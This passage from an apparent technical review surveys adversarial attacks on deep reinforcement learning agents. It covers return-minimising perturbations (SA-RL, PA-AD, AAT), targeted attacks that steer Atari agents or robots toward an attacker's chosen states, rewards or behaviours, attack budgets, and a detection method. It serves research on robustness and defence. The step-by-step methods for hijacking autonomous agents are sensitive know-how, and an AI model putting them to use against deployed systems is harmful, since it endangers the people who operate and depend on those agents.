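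The worst-action attack could instead use Q-values computed for a victim that always plays as badly as possible. In this example, that would correctly mark a₁ as the worst action in s₁. Sun and colleagues show that this version can also fail. If a state offers three actions with high, medium and low rewards, the attacker aims only to make the low-reward action more likely, regardless of whether the added probability comes from the high-reward action or the medium one, even though that affects the return.

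These proofs show only that a failure can happen, not how often it happens in a real game. In the example, the step-level attack still removed 11.5 of a possible 14.1 points. The shortfall grows with the attacker's influence over the earlier choice and with the gap between the safe exit and the trap.

### The attacker's own decision problem

An attacker who wants the strongest attack has to plan ahead, much as the victim did when it learned to play. Zhang and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Their version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of all the observations that the attacker may show the victim in place of s. The game continues from the real state.

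For a fixed victim policy π, the value of a state under the strongest attack satisfies

V(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the minimum runs over the observations ŝ in B(s), and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Unlike the victim's own Q-values, V(s′) on the right-hand side already includes the effects of future attacks. Starting from any guess and applying the formula repeatedly leads to the correct values. In the example above, the formula gives −8 for s₂, and then −6.7 for s₁.

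The attacker therefore faces an ordinary decision process of its own. Its actions are the observations it shows the victim, and its reward is −r whenever the victim earns r. Under mild conditions, this process has an optimal policy, and reinforcement learning algorithms can search for it.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing several traps to reach a target. The attacker can make the agent believe it is in a neighbouring square. Without an attack, the agent reaches the target. Under the optimal attack, it repeatedly walks into a trap and loses a point each time. The agent stores its policy in a table, so the attack can't be exploiting a quirk of a neural network. The policy itself is fragile, because a good move in one square can be disastrous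 in a neighbouring one.

For larger problems, they train a neural network as the attacker, a method Sun and colleagues call SA-RL. At each step, the attacker observes the real state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. An algorithm such as PPO uses these rewards to update the attacker. SA-RL doesn't need the victim's gradients or weights, but it has to run the victim in its environment for a very large number of steps.

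This becomes impractical when the observations are images, since the attacker has to learn to output a whole image's worth of pixel changes at every step. Sun and colleagues reduce the problem by noting that a perturbation matters only through its effect on the victim's action probabilities. Pong has 28,224 inputs but only six actions. They call their method Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD) and split the work between two components:

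1. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, observes the state and chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. For a deterministic victim it names an action. For a stochastic victim it gives a direction, such as "more of a₁, less of a₃".
2. An "actor", which doesn't learn, computes a perturbation that pushes the victim as far as possible in that direction within the budget. Against a deterministic victim, it maximises π(â | s + δ) − max π(a | s + δ), where â is the named action and the maximum runs over all the others. This is the familiar targeted attack on a classifier, and one step of FGSM is enough to approximate it.
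3. The victim acts, and the director learns from the negative of the victim's reward.

In the two-state example, the director would try both directions in s₁ and learn that encouraging a₁ reduces the victim's total reward more. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director needs to consider only full pushes, and the best possible director gives the strongest possible attack. In practice, training may not find that director, and FGSM may not find the actor's best perturbation. PA-AD also needs white-box access to the victim, which SA-RL doesn't need.

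### How the objectives compare in practice

Sun and colleagues compared these attacks on DQN agents in seven Atari games and averaged each result over 1,000 episodes. The budgets are L∞ limits on changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The Pong budget, 0.0002, is about a twentieth of a grey level. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Game | ε | No attack | Best-action | Lowest-Q | Maximum-difference | SA-RL | PA-AD |
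|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

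PA-AD did the most damage in every game. In Pong it reduced the agent's score to −21, the lowest possible, with a budget at which random noise had no effect.

The lowest-Q attack, which represents Pattanaik and colleagues' approach in this comparison, was weaker than the best-action attack in six of the seven games. In Pong, the best-action attack lowered the agent's score by 31 points and the lowest-Q attack by only 7, even though the lowest-Q attack took ten gradient steps per frame and the best-action attack took one. Sun and colleagues don't explain the result. A likely reason is that, at such small budgets, the attacker often can't make the agent choose the worst action. An attacker who aims only for that action may then change nothing, even when it could have caused some other change of action. The Q-values may also be less accurate for bad actions, which a well-trained agent rarely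 takes. Pattanaik and colleagues were right that the best-action goal can miss the most harmful action, but aiming for that action is not generally the better strategy.

SA-RL's objective is also optimal in theory, but the attack barely affected the Atari agents when trained for as many steps as PA-AD. It did much better on simulated robots, whose observations contain 11 to 111 numbers. The next table combines results from Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues for ordinary PPO agents, which earn reward mainly for moving forward. The critic attack follows Pattanaik and colleagues.

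| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Maximum-difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On two of the four robots, the critic attack did less damage than random noise, probably partly because PPO does not learn Q-values. Robust Sarsa, which learns its own Q-values, came much closer to the learned attacks. In HalfCheetah and Ant, though, Robust Sarsa only made the robot stop, whereas SA-RL made it run in the wrong direction and collect negative rewards. A stopped robot looks thoroughly defeated when measured by changed actions, but an attacker who minimises the return can still push it lower.

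The learned attacks take more effort to set up, and their results depend on tuning. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for each method on Walker2d. With SA-RL, most combinations left the victim's return between 4,000 and 4,500, almost as high as without an attack, and only one brought it below 2,000. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations brought it below 2,000. Someone who trains a single adversary and sees little damage therefore can't conclude that the agent is robust.

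A defence that seems to work against a step-level attack can also fail against a planned one. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents under the critic attack, then tested them against six kinds of attack, including SA-RL. The lowest return for these agents was below that of ordinary agents on Hopper (291 against 636) and Walker2d (733 against 1,086). The extra training helped on the other two robots, but the return on Ant still fell to −672.

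### Perturbations linked over time

SA-RL and PA-AD plan ahead but choose each perturbation from the current state alone. He and colleagues argued in 2026 that each perturbation should also depend on earlier ones. Their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) treats an attack as a sequence to continue, as a language model continues a text. It learns from recordings of the states, the victim's actions and the perturbations in earlier attacks on the victim, such as FGSM or random noise.

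AAT reads this history through three windows of increasing length, so that it can pick up both short and long patterns. From the recordings, it also estimates each perturbation's advantage, meaning how much more harm it did than usual in that state:

A = Q(s, a, δ) − V(s, a)

where Q and V now measure value to the attacker. Such estimates can be far too high for situations that are rare in the recordings, so AAT replaces A with A/(1 + λ|A|), which can't exceed 1/λ. During an attack, it predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match.

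In Breakout, AAT cut the scores of four kinds of agent from 356–427 points to 6–8. It was also the strongest attack when the attacker had to work from a stand-in policy, cutting scores to 20–28 points, compared with 41–48 for the next-best method. Against Pong agents with three different defences, AAT was strongest in eight of twelve cases. PA-AD or AdvRL-GAN, another attack trained by reinforcement learning, was strongest in the other four. In a football simulation, gradient-based attacks often made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent, which harms the team more.

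It is less clear whether the link to earlier perturbations explains these results. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the strongest attacker needs no memory if the victim reacts only to its current observation. History can still help if the observation leaves out part of the real state, if the attacker doesn't know the victim's policy, or if history makes a good attack easier to learn. AAT did improve when He and colleagues increased the number of windows from one to three, but even the single window covered five steps, so this doesn't compare memory with no memory.

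The comparison with PA-AD needs similar care. In the white-box Breakout tests, PA-AD was weaker than plain FGSM against all four agents. He and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD's focus on the current state, but FGSM also uses only the current state. The best possible PA-AD attack is at least as strong as any FGSM attack within the same budget, so the PA-AD attackers in this test must have been suboptimal because of training, tuning or the actor's approximation. Sun and colleagues found the opposite order in Breakout against A2C, a close relative of A3C. PA-AD left the agent with 44 points, compared with 86 under the best-action attack.

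AAT depends heavily on how harmful its recorded attacks were. When He and colleagues trained it on attacks that had cut the victim's return by more than 80%, it lowered a DQN agent's score in Seaquest from 2,385 to 360. When they trained it on recordings of random perturbations, it lowered the score only to 2,326. An attacker who has never done much harm to the victim therefore has little to train AAT on, whereas PA-AD and SA-RL can discover a harmful attack by trial and error.

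## How can an attacker steer an agent to a chosen state or goal?

An attacker who minimises the return does not choose how the agent fails. Against a self-driving car, such an attacker would probably cause a crash, because a crash brings the largest penalty. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes attackers with other aims, such as slowing the car at one crossing to cause congestion, or steering it to a particular shop. Either attack might reduce the car's reward only slightly. These aims require a targeted attack. The targets used against classifiers are too narrow, because no single label or action amounts to reaching a shop.

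### From a target label to a target reward

Researchers have replaced the target label with four other kinds of target. In the table, † marks whatever the attacker has chosen.

| Target | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Label l† | The classifier gives the perturbed image the label l† |
| Action a† | The victim takes a† at the attacked step |
| State s† | The victim is in s† after H steps |
| Policy π† | The victim acts as π† would, throughout the episode |
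| Reward r† | The victim collects a high return, counted in r† instead of its own reward |

A target action is the closest equivalent to a target label, and Pattanaik and colleagues' worst action is one example. When actions are continuous, a victim will almost never output one exact number, so the definition needs adjusting. *SEBA* (2025), a black-box attack on agents that see images, counts an attack as successful when one component of the action, which runs from −1 to 1, falls inside a chosen interval. Success rates then depend on the interval's width. If a victim's actions were spread evenly over the range, an interval from 0 to 1 would contain half of them without any attack.

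Target states, policies and rewards all concern what happens over many steps. Tretschk and colleagues argue that a reward is the more flexible choice because it can encode a target state. To do this, the attacker sets

r†(s) = 1 if s = s†, and 0 otherwise.

If the attacker's reward r† is 1 on the first visit to the target state s† and 0 otherwise, reaching s† at step k contributes γᵏ⁻¹ to the return, so an attacker who maximises the return also gets the victim there as early as possible. An attacker who needs the victim there at exactly step H can make the reward count only at that step. Many goals that can be written as rewards, such as "keep hitting the ball to the centre", can't be written as a single target state. Reward degradation can also be written as a reward for the attacker, with r† = −r.

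### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues introduced the first attack that aims for a state. Their enchanting attack lures the victim from its current state to s† in H steps. They split the problem in two by first asking which actions would lead to s† if the attacker held the joystick, and then making the victim take those actions. At each step, the attack works as follows:

1. A video prediction model takes the current frames and a series of possible actions, and generates the frame that those actions should lead to. It learns from recordings of the game and needs no information about the victim.
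2. The attacker plans with the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling. It draws 2,000 random action sequences of length H, predicts the final frame for each, and ranks them by the L2 distance between that frame and s†. It keeps the best 400 and adjusts the probability of each action at each step to match them, so that the next 2,000 samples resemble the best of the last batch. After what seem to be five rounds, the sequence with the closest predicted ending becomes the plan.
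3. A Carlini–Wagner perturbation makes the first planned action the victim's top choice. The search for it stops once the largest pixel change is below 0.007, just under two grey levels.
4. The victim acts on the perturbed frames, and the real game moves on.
5. The attacker discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the state that the game has actually reached.

The attacker replans in the last step because a perturbation may fail and leave the victim in a state outside the old plan. Replanning also limits the harm from errors in the predicted frames.

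Planning takes a lot of computation. With six actions and a horizon of 40 steps, there are about 10³¹ possible sequences. Five rounds of 2,000 samples cover only 10,000 of them, but still require predicting 400,000 frames before the first action. If the attacker replans at every step, with the horizon shrinking by one each time, the whole attack requires 8.2 million predicted frames. This is practical in an emulator that can be paused between steps, but not in a moving car.

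Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. They let the agent play for a while, saved the game, then played a random sequence of H actions and recorded the final state as the target. They then restored the saved game and tried to lure the agent to that target. They used ten starting points, spread from the beginning of an average episode to 90% of the way through, and nine values of H from 1 to 120.

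For horizons below 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately. The abstract reports the 70% figure without these limits. If each starting point gave one trial per horizon, each success rate comes from only ten trials, and seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%.

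### Does reaching a similar picture amount to control?

Lin and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the Euclidean distance between the final frame and the target frame, divided by the image resolution, was at most 1. "Resolution" could mean more than one thing here. Suppose the frame is 84 × 84 and pixel values run from 0 to 255. If resolution means the width, the rule allows a root-mean-square difference of one grey level, which is strict. If it means the number of pixels, the rule allows 84 grey levels, and almost any two frames of Pong would pass. The failures in the harder games suggest something closer to the strict reading.

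Even a strict pixel distance is a poor measure of control, because it gives every pixel the same weight. In Pong, the ball covers only a few pixels, yet its position decides the point. Two frames can therefore have a small pixel distance but lead to very different outcomes. Frames can also differ in many pixels that don't affect play, such as the digits of the score.

The test has no baseline either. Even without an attack, the agent would sometimes end up near the target, especially at a horizon of one step, since successive frames are nearly the same. Without knowing how often this happens, it is hard to tell how much of the 70% is due to the attack.

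Random targets are certain to be reachable if the game's own randomness doesn't interfere, and the researchers can't favour their method by picking easy ones. But random moves tend to cancel out, so many of these targets probably lie close to the starting point. The states an attacker would care about, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, may require a long and precise series of actions. At Atari's usual 60 frames per second and four frames per action, 40 steps last less than three seconds. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can steer an agent over a short range in games that a model can predict, but only weak evidence that an attacker could cause a particular disaster.

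### Making a Pong agent play for a different reward

Tretschk and colleagues dropped the planner and trained a neural network to produce the perturbations. The network, written g, receives the same frames x as the victim, and the victim receives x + g(x). They treated the two networks together as one DQN,

Q(x + g(x), a)

and trained it in the normal way for the attacker's reward r†, adjusting the weights of g while the victim's weights stayed fixed. This requires white-box access, because the training signal has to pass back through the victim to reach g. Once g is ready, each perturbation takes a single forward pass.

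The victim's outputs originally estimated points won in Pong, and training pushes them to estimate future returns of r† instead. The perturbation therefore has to change the values themselves, although changing only their order would be enough to control the victim's actions.

The attacker's goal was to make the victim send the ball to the centre of the opponent's line. The victim earned one point of r† whenever the ball reached the middle fifth of that line, whether or not the opponent's paddle was there. All eight victims had been trained to win. Three were ready-made agents from OpenAI, trained on 200 million frames, and Tretschk and colleagues trained the other five on 80 million frames each. They trained a separate perturbation network for every victim, then ran each victim with its network for 40,000 frames from five random seeds.

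Without an attack, the victims collected about 100 centre points in 40,000 frames, because some of their winning shots happened to go through the middle. Five agents trained from scratch for the centre reward collected far more centre points but did poorly at winning. Under attack, the eight victims, which had been trained only to win, matched these five agents on the centre reward.

The attack limited the L2 norm of each perturbation to about 2.8 (papers scale this budget in different ways). A person could see the changes, but they would not hinder a human player. Larger budgets did not reliably improve the attack. The results varied more between agents, and Tretschk and colleagues suspected that training had become unstable.

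They also tried a simpler attack, adapted from Behzadan and Munir's work on agents that are still learning. One of the centre specialists chose an action for each frame, and targeted FGSM tried to make the victim take it. Results depended on the victim:

| Victims | Share of chosen actions that FGSM induced | Centre points |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents trained by Tretschk and colleagues | 86% to 95% | About as many as the specialists |
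| Three OpenAI agents | 49% to 61% | Far fewer |

The OpenAI agents had trained for longer and with fewer random moves late in training, which may have made them harder to fool with FGSM. The trained perturbation network worked on both groups, but a ready-made attack plus a planner worked just as well on the five weaker victims. The advantage of training a perturbation network therefore depends on how hard the victim is to fool.

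Tretschk and colleagues conclude that an attacker can impose "an arbitrary adversarial reward", but they tested only one reward in one game. That reward was also convenient, because the victims already hit the centre often by accident, which gave the perturbation network frequent feedback from the start. With a reward for reaching one rare state, the network would have nothing to learn from until the victim happened to reach that state. The enchanting attack avoids this problem because its planner compares predicted frames with the target and can make gradual progress. Its video model can also be reused for any number of targets, while the perturbation network needs a new training run for each goal.

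### Following a target policy

A centre specialist that picks the victim's actions is an example of a target policy. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) proposed attacks that lure an agent into consistently following a target policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker can write the policy by hand or train it for any reward, including the negative of the victim's own. In *CopyCAT* (2020), the same researchers argue that targeting a policy is more general than targeting the victim's least-preferred action or one dangerous state.

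They also wanted an attack fast enough to use during play, which rules out Carlini–Wagner perturbations. Even FGSM needs a gradient for each frame. CopyCAT prepares one mask, or fixed pattern of pixel changes, for each action. To find the mask δₐ for action a, it maximises

E[log π(a | f(oₜ + δₐ, earlier observations))] − α‖δₐ‖₂

where oₜ is the latest frame and f is the step that stacks it with earlier frames. The average E runs over 10,000 frames recorded from the victim's play, and no pixel may change by more than ε. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, but that would reward larger masks, and the stated purpose of the term is to make them smaller.) Because the mask has to work on thousands of frames, it should push the victim towards action a whatever is on the screen.

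During play, the target policy selects an action based on the state of the game, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the latest frame, leaving the older frames in the victim's memory unchanged. Hussenot and colleagues consider this more realistic than earlier attacks, which altered all four stacked frames and so assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's memory.

The victims in their experiment were DQN agents, and the target policy came from Rainbow, a later and stronger relative of DQN. They used games where Rainbow scores higher, so a successful attack should raise the victim's score to Rainbow's level. This is a good design because almost any disturbance can lower a score, but it is hard to play better by accident. Two different policies can still earn the same score, so they also counted how often the victim took the action that Rainbow chose.

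In Space Invaders, H.E.R.O. and Air Raid, CopyCAT's masks made the victim take the chosen action more than 99% of the time, and the victim's return matched the target policy's. Targeted FGSM, restricted to the latest frame, reached a success rate of at most about 75% in Space Invaders and never matched the target policy's return in any of the three games. CopyCAT also fell short of that return when its budget allowed a success rate of only 85%, which means the victim took a different action about once every seven steps.

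Making a DQN copy Rainbow is a fairly modest goal, since both agents had learned to score points in the same game. Hussenot and colleagues therefore also attacked DQNs with random weights. The attack made these copy Rainbow too, but plain FGSM now worked at least as well as the masks, so this result mainly shows that an untrained network is easier to manipulate. In a black-box test on Air Raid, they used four stand-in networks to compute 100 candidate masks per action, then queried the victim to choose the best ones. This worked, though less well than using the victim's weights.

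### Showing the attacker's network what to imitate

An attacker may be able to demonstrate a behaviour without having a policy that performs it or a reward that describes it. Yamabe and colleagues built an attack for this case. They write the victim's behaviour under attack as a combined policy,

(π ∘ ν)(a | s) = Σ ν(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ)

where the sum runs over the false observations ŝ that the attacker may show in state s. The attacker wants this combined policy to be as close as possible to π†. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrations, solves a problem of the same form, but it normally needs to adjust the whole policy by gradients, and an attacker without the victim's weights can't do that.

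Their solution is to treat the victim as part of the environment, as SA-RL does. They prove that, for the usual measures of distance between policies, a suitable reward makes the best attack in that environment also the closest imitation. Their Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) learns this reward during training:

1. The attacker records the desired behaviour a number of times. The main tests used 20 episodes, and four worked nearly as well.
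2. The attacker's network shows the victim false observations, and the victim acts on them.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour from the recordings.
4. The attacker's network earns more reward the more the discriminator mistakes the victim's behaviour for the recordings.

One version of BIA compares only the sequences of states, so the attacker doesn't need to see the victim's actions. Yamabe and colleagues call this the "no-box" setting. The name suggests less access than the attack needs, because the attacker must still feed the victim false observations throughout training and watch the results.

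The BIA experiments used simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark. Each victim had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the attacker wanted it to do the opposite. The attacker could shift each observed value by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the average return for three pairs of tasks, measured by the reward for the attacker's task. PGD used the victim's weights and the target policy to push the victim's action towards the target policy's, treating each step separately. SA-RL was trained here to maximise the attacker's reward, which BIA did not have access to.

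| Attacker's task | Agent trained for it | Random noise | PGD | SA-RL | BIA | BIA, actions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 4,036 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 506 | 566 | 557 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 4,626 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 1,445 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 1,906 |
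| Unlock door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,421 | 3,336 | 3,123 |

BIA performed almost as well as SA-RL, although it learned only from recordings. PGD had more information but was much weaker on most tasks, because it ignored later steps and at many states could not find a perturbation that produced the desired action.

It was much easier to make a victim close a window than open one. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the failures to the gap between the victim's normal behavior and the behavior the attacker wants. A perturbation within a small budget can only bring out actions that the victim already takes in similar-looking situations. If opening a window requires movements that a window-closing agent never makes, there may be no false observations that would produce them. Attacks with "arbitrary" goals are therefore limited to the victim's existing repertoire, and the budget determines how much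 of that repertoire the attacker can use in each state.

Defences built around the victim's own reward worked poorly. One kind trains the agent against a learned attacker that minimises the agent's return, which was not the aim of the attacks tested here. In the window-closing task, the strongest attack still earned an attacker's reward of 4,270, compared with 4,505 against an undefended agent. In one of the tap-turning tasks, the training helped the attacker, raising its reward from 3,031 to 4,383.

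Zhang and colleagues penalized policies that change sharply under perturbation, which worked much better and cut the window figure to 485. The penalty requires no assumption about the attacker's goal, since a victim whose actions barely change is hard to steer anywhere. However, it lowered the agents' performance on their own tasks. Yamabe and colleagues reduced this loss by making the penalty strongest early in an episode, when a diversion can affect everything that follows, and relaxing it later. Their agents scored 28.2% higher on average without an attack and were about as robust, except that an attacker could still make one close a drawer.

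These observations were short lists of numbers. Like SA-RL, BIA is less effective on images, so it doesn't replace CopyCAT or the perturbation networks used on Atari.

### A human at the controls

Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, had a person do the planning. They attacked robots controlled by diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a short series of movements that suits the camera image. These robots had learned by copying demonstrations, not from rewards, so the results extend the earlier work to a different kind of agent.

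The attacker prepares four patches, one each for forward, backward, left and right. The attacker optimises each patch to maximise the robot's average movement in that direction over many camera images, passing gradients through the whole refinement process. A patch covers a quarter of the image and may change pixels by up to 64 grey levels, so it is clearly visible. During the attack, a person watches the robot and holds down a key to insert the matching patch into the camera feed. When the person releases the key, the robot returns to its original task.

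Four researchers each made ten attempts at each of four tasks: pushing a block, flying a simulated delivery drone, and driving a simulated and a real robot through a room. All 160 attempts reached a target that the robot had never learned to reach. The patches were less reliable, shifting the simulated indoor robot's movement in the right direction for only 66% to 70% of test images.

The operators could make up for this because they saw and corrected each error. Yin and colleagues tested the effect of these corrections in the block-pushing task by comparing a patch held down for 150 steps with patches that a person switched as needed. The robot drifted further and further off course with the held patch, but stayed close to the line when the operator switched patches. CopyCAT also chose each action from the current state of the game, yet it failed at 85%. The tasks may explain the difference,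 since a robot that turns the wrong way can usually turn back, while a wrong move in Space Invaders can lose the agent a life.

The comparison attack, which tried to match a target policy, failed in all 160 attempts, but it was a weak baseline. Yin and colleagues obtained the target policy by moving the goal in the scene and recording what the victim did. In the block-pushing task, the victim had trained with one fixed goal and behaved almost the same wherever the goal was, so there was no useful behaviour to copy. A separately trained target policy, like the Rainbow agents that CopyCAT used, would have been a fairer test. Yin and colleagues' comparison with earlier attacks also omits CopyCAT, although CopyCAT had already used one reusable perturbation per action. The comparison lists the enchanting attack as lacking real-time intervention. That attack also reacts to the state actually reached,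 but its planning and perturbations are slow to compute.

The attacker still needs the robot's model weights to prepare the patches and access to its camera feed to insert them. This was also true for the real robot, because the patches were added digitally rather than printed and placed in the room.

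## How is an attack budget counted over an episode?

An attack on a single image has one budget, the size of the change, but an attack on an agent can last for hundreds of steps, so the attacker may have several things to limit.

| Budget | What it limits | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step size (ε) | The change to any one observation | Someone may look closely at a single frame |
| Step budget (Γ) | The number of perturbed steps | Each perturbed step is another chance to be noticed |
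| Total distortion | The combined size of all the perturbations | Someone may compare a whole recording with the original |
| Perturbations computed | How often the attacker works out a new perturbation | The agent may act faster than the attacker can compute |
| Duration | The time from the first perturbed step to the last | The attacker may have access only for a while |

The uniform attack limits only ε. Many later attacks do the same, including the one by He and colleagues, which links perturbations over time but limits only the L2 norm of each one.

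### A cap on the number of perturbed steps

Lin and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem with a step budget as

minimise over b₁, …, b_L and δ₁, …, δ_L: R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L)

subject to three conditions:

- s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ
- bₜ is 0 or 1
- b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

L is the length of the episode, R₁ is the expected return from the first step, and s̄ₜ is what the victim sees at step t. The attacker adds the perturbation δₜ when bₜ is 1, and the victim sees the true observation when bₜ is 0. Γ is meant to be much smaller than L.

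These conditions don't limit the size of δₜ, so taken literally they would let the attacker replace a whole frame. Lin and colleagues limit the size only when they craft the perturbations. They also don't fix Γ in their experiments. Their attack perturbs a step whenever a measure of the victim's preference passes a threshold, so the number of perturbed steps can vary from game to game, and they report the share of steps attacked.

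The problem is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some unknowns (the switches) are whole numbers and others (the pixel changes) are continuous. Gradients can improve the pixel changes but can't move a switch smoothly from 0 to 1. Trying every schedule is infeasible even with the cap, because an attacker who may perturb 125 steps of a 1,250-step game still has about 10^175 schedules to choose from.

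Feedback makes this worse, because the attacker has to play out a schedule to judge it, several times if the game is random. The attacker also can't judge the steps one at a time. If an agent can recover with its paddle after one wrong move but not after two in a row, attacking either step alone achieves nothing, while attacking both makes the agent lose the point.

An attacker can decide when to perturb during play, without listing schedules in advance, by treating the number of perturbations left as part of the state. At each step, the attacker compares saving a perturbation with using one and continuing with one fewer. If the game is small enough to store in a table, this gives an exact solution, and the table is only Γ + 1 times as large. Pong has far too many possible screens for a table, so the attacker has to approximate the solution.

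*Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which attacks driving policies, keeps this formulation's on/off variables and cap Γ but maximises the attacker's discounted reward. It likewise describes the problem as hard to solve, with complexity that rises quickly as episodes get longer.

### Four schedules in Pong

Kos and Song compared several ways of spreading FGSM perturbations over a game of Pong, all with ε = 0.001. The table assumes a game of about 1,250 frames, a length inferred from their figures. Total distortion is the sum of ε over the perturbed frames.

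| Schedule | Frames perturbed | Perturbations computed | Total distortion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New perturbation every frame | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1.25 | Strong |
| New perturbation every tenth frame, nothing in between | 125 | 125 | 0.125 | Weak |
| New perturbation every tenth frame, reused in between | 1,250 | 125 | 1.25 | As strong as every frame |
| New perturbation when the victim's value estimate is high | about 120 | about 120 | 0.12 | Strong |

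The second and third schedules need the same amount of computation, but only the third works. Reusing a perturbation saves nine-tenths of the gradient calculations but doesn't hide the attack, because every frame the victim sees is still altered. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs a different schedule from one who has a slow computer.

Value-guided timing keeps both counts low, but neither count includes the computation needed to decide when to act. The attacker must run the victim's value function on every clean frame, which takes one forward pass per frame. This is less computation than a gradient, but it requires constant access to the victim's input.

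Kos and Song tested these schedules on one game with one kind of agent, but *Minimalistic Attacks* provides some independent support for reusing perturbations. It tested a search that starts from the perturbation found for the previously attacked frame. In six Atari games, this search was much faster than one with a random start, and sometimes the old perturbation worked on the new frame without further search. CopyCAT takes reuse further by computing its masks before play, so the attacker computes no new perturbations during the episode.

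### The same ε in different papers

Even the per-step budget is hard to compare between papers. Huang and colleagues set their L2 limit to ε√d, where d is the number of input values, while Tretschk and colleagues set theirs to εd. With 28,224 input values, the second limit is 168 times the first at the same ε.

The next table converts four stated limits to a common scale, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per input value when a perturbation uses its whole budget.

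| Paper | Stated ε | Input values | Greatest L2 norm | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song | 0.001 (L∞) | 1,764 | 0.042 | 0.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.001 (L2, scaled by √d) | 28,224 | 0.168 | 0.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.007 (L∞) | 28,224 | 1.18 | 1.8 |
| Tretschk and colleagues | 0.0001 (L2, scaled by d) | 28,224 | 2.82 | 4.3 |

Tretschk and colleagues state the smallest ε but allow the largest perturbation. Their limit is about 17 times that of Huang and colleagues and would be ε = 0.0168 in Huang's notation. This explains why people could see the perturbations.

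Even after converting the units, the budgets aren't directly comparable because the number of inputs also matters. Kos and Song allow the same change per pixel as Huang and colleagues, but their victim has one-sixteenth as many inputs. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the same ε would change the output about one-sixteenth as much if the weights were of similar size.

Some papers use ε differently. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), in which the attacker tampers with rewards, uses ε for the fraction of steps poisoned and B for the budget. An ε of 0.4 there means the attacker poisons 40% of the steps. As an L∞ limit on pixels, the same value would allow each pixel to change by up to 102 grey levels.

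### Are fewer perturbed steps harder to detect?

Lin and colleagues gave detection as a reason for limiting the number of perturbed steps. Later in 2017, three of them helped to build a detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017). It uses a model trained to predict the current frame from the previous frames and the agent's actions. At each step, the detector gives both the predicted and the observed frame to the victim's policy, and flags the observed frame if the two resulting sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold. The previous frames may also be perturbed, but those perturbations are designed to fool the policy and have little effect on the prediction model.

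They tested it on DQN agents in five Atari games, against FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner method, all with an L∞ limit of 0.003. It did better than three detectors designed for single images, and it kept working through attacks on 200 consecutive frames.

These tests don't show whether sparse attacks are harder to detect. Lin, Liu and colleagues measured detection at only one attack rate, perturbing each step with probability one-half. In another experiment they varied the rate from 0 to 1, but measured the agent's score when it acted on the predicted frame after each alarm.

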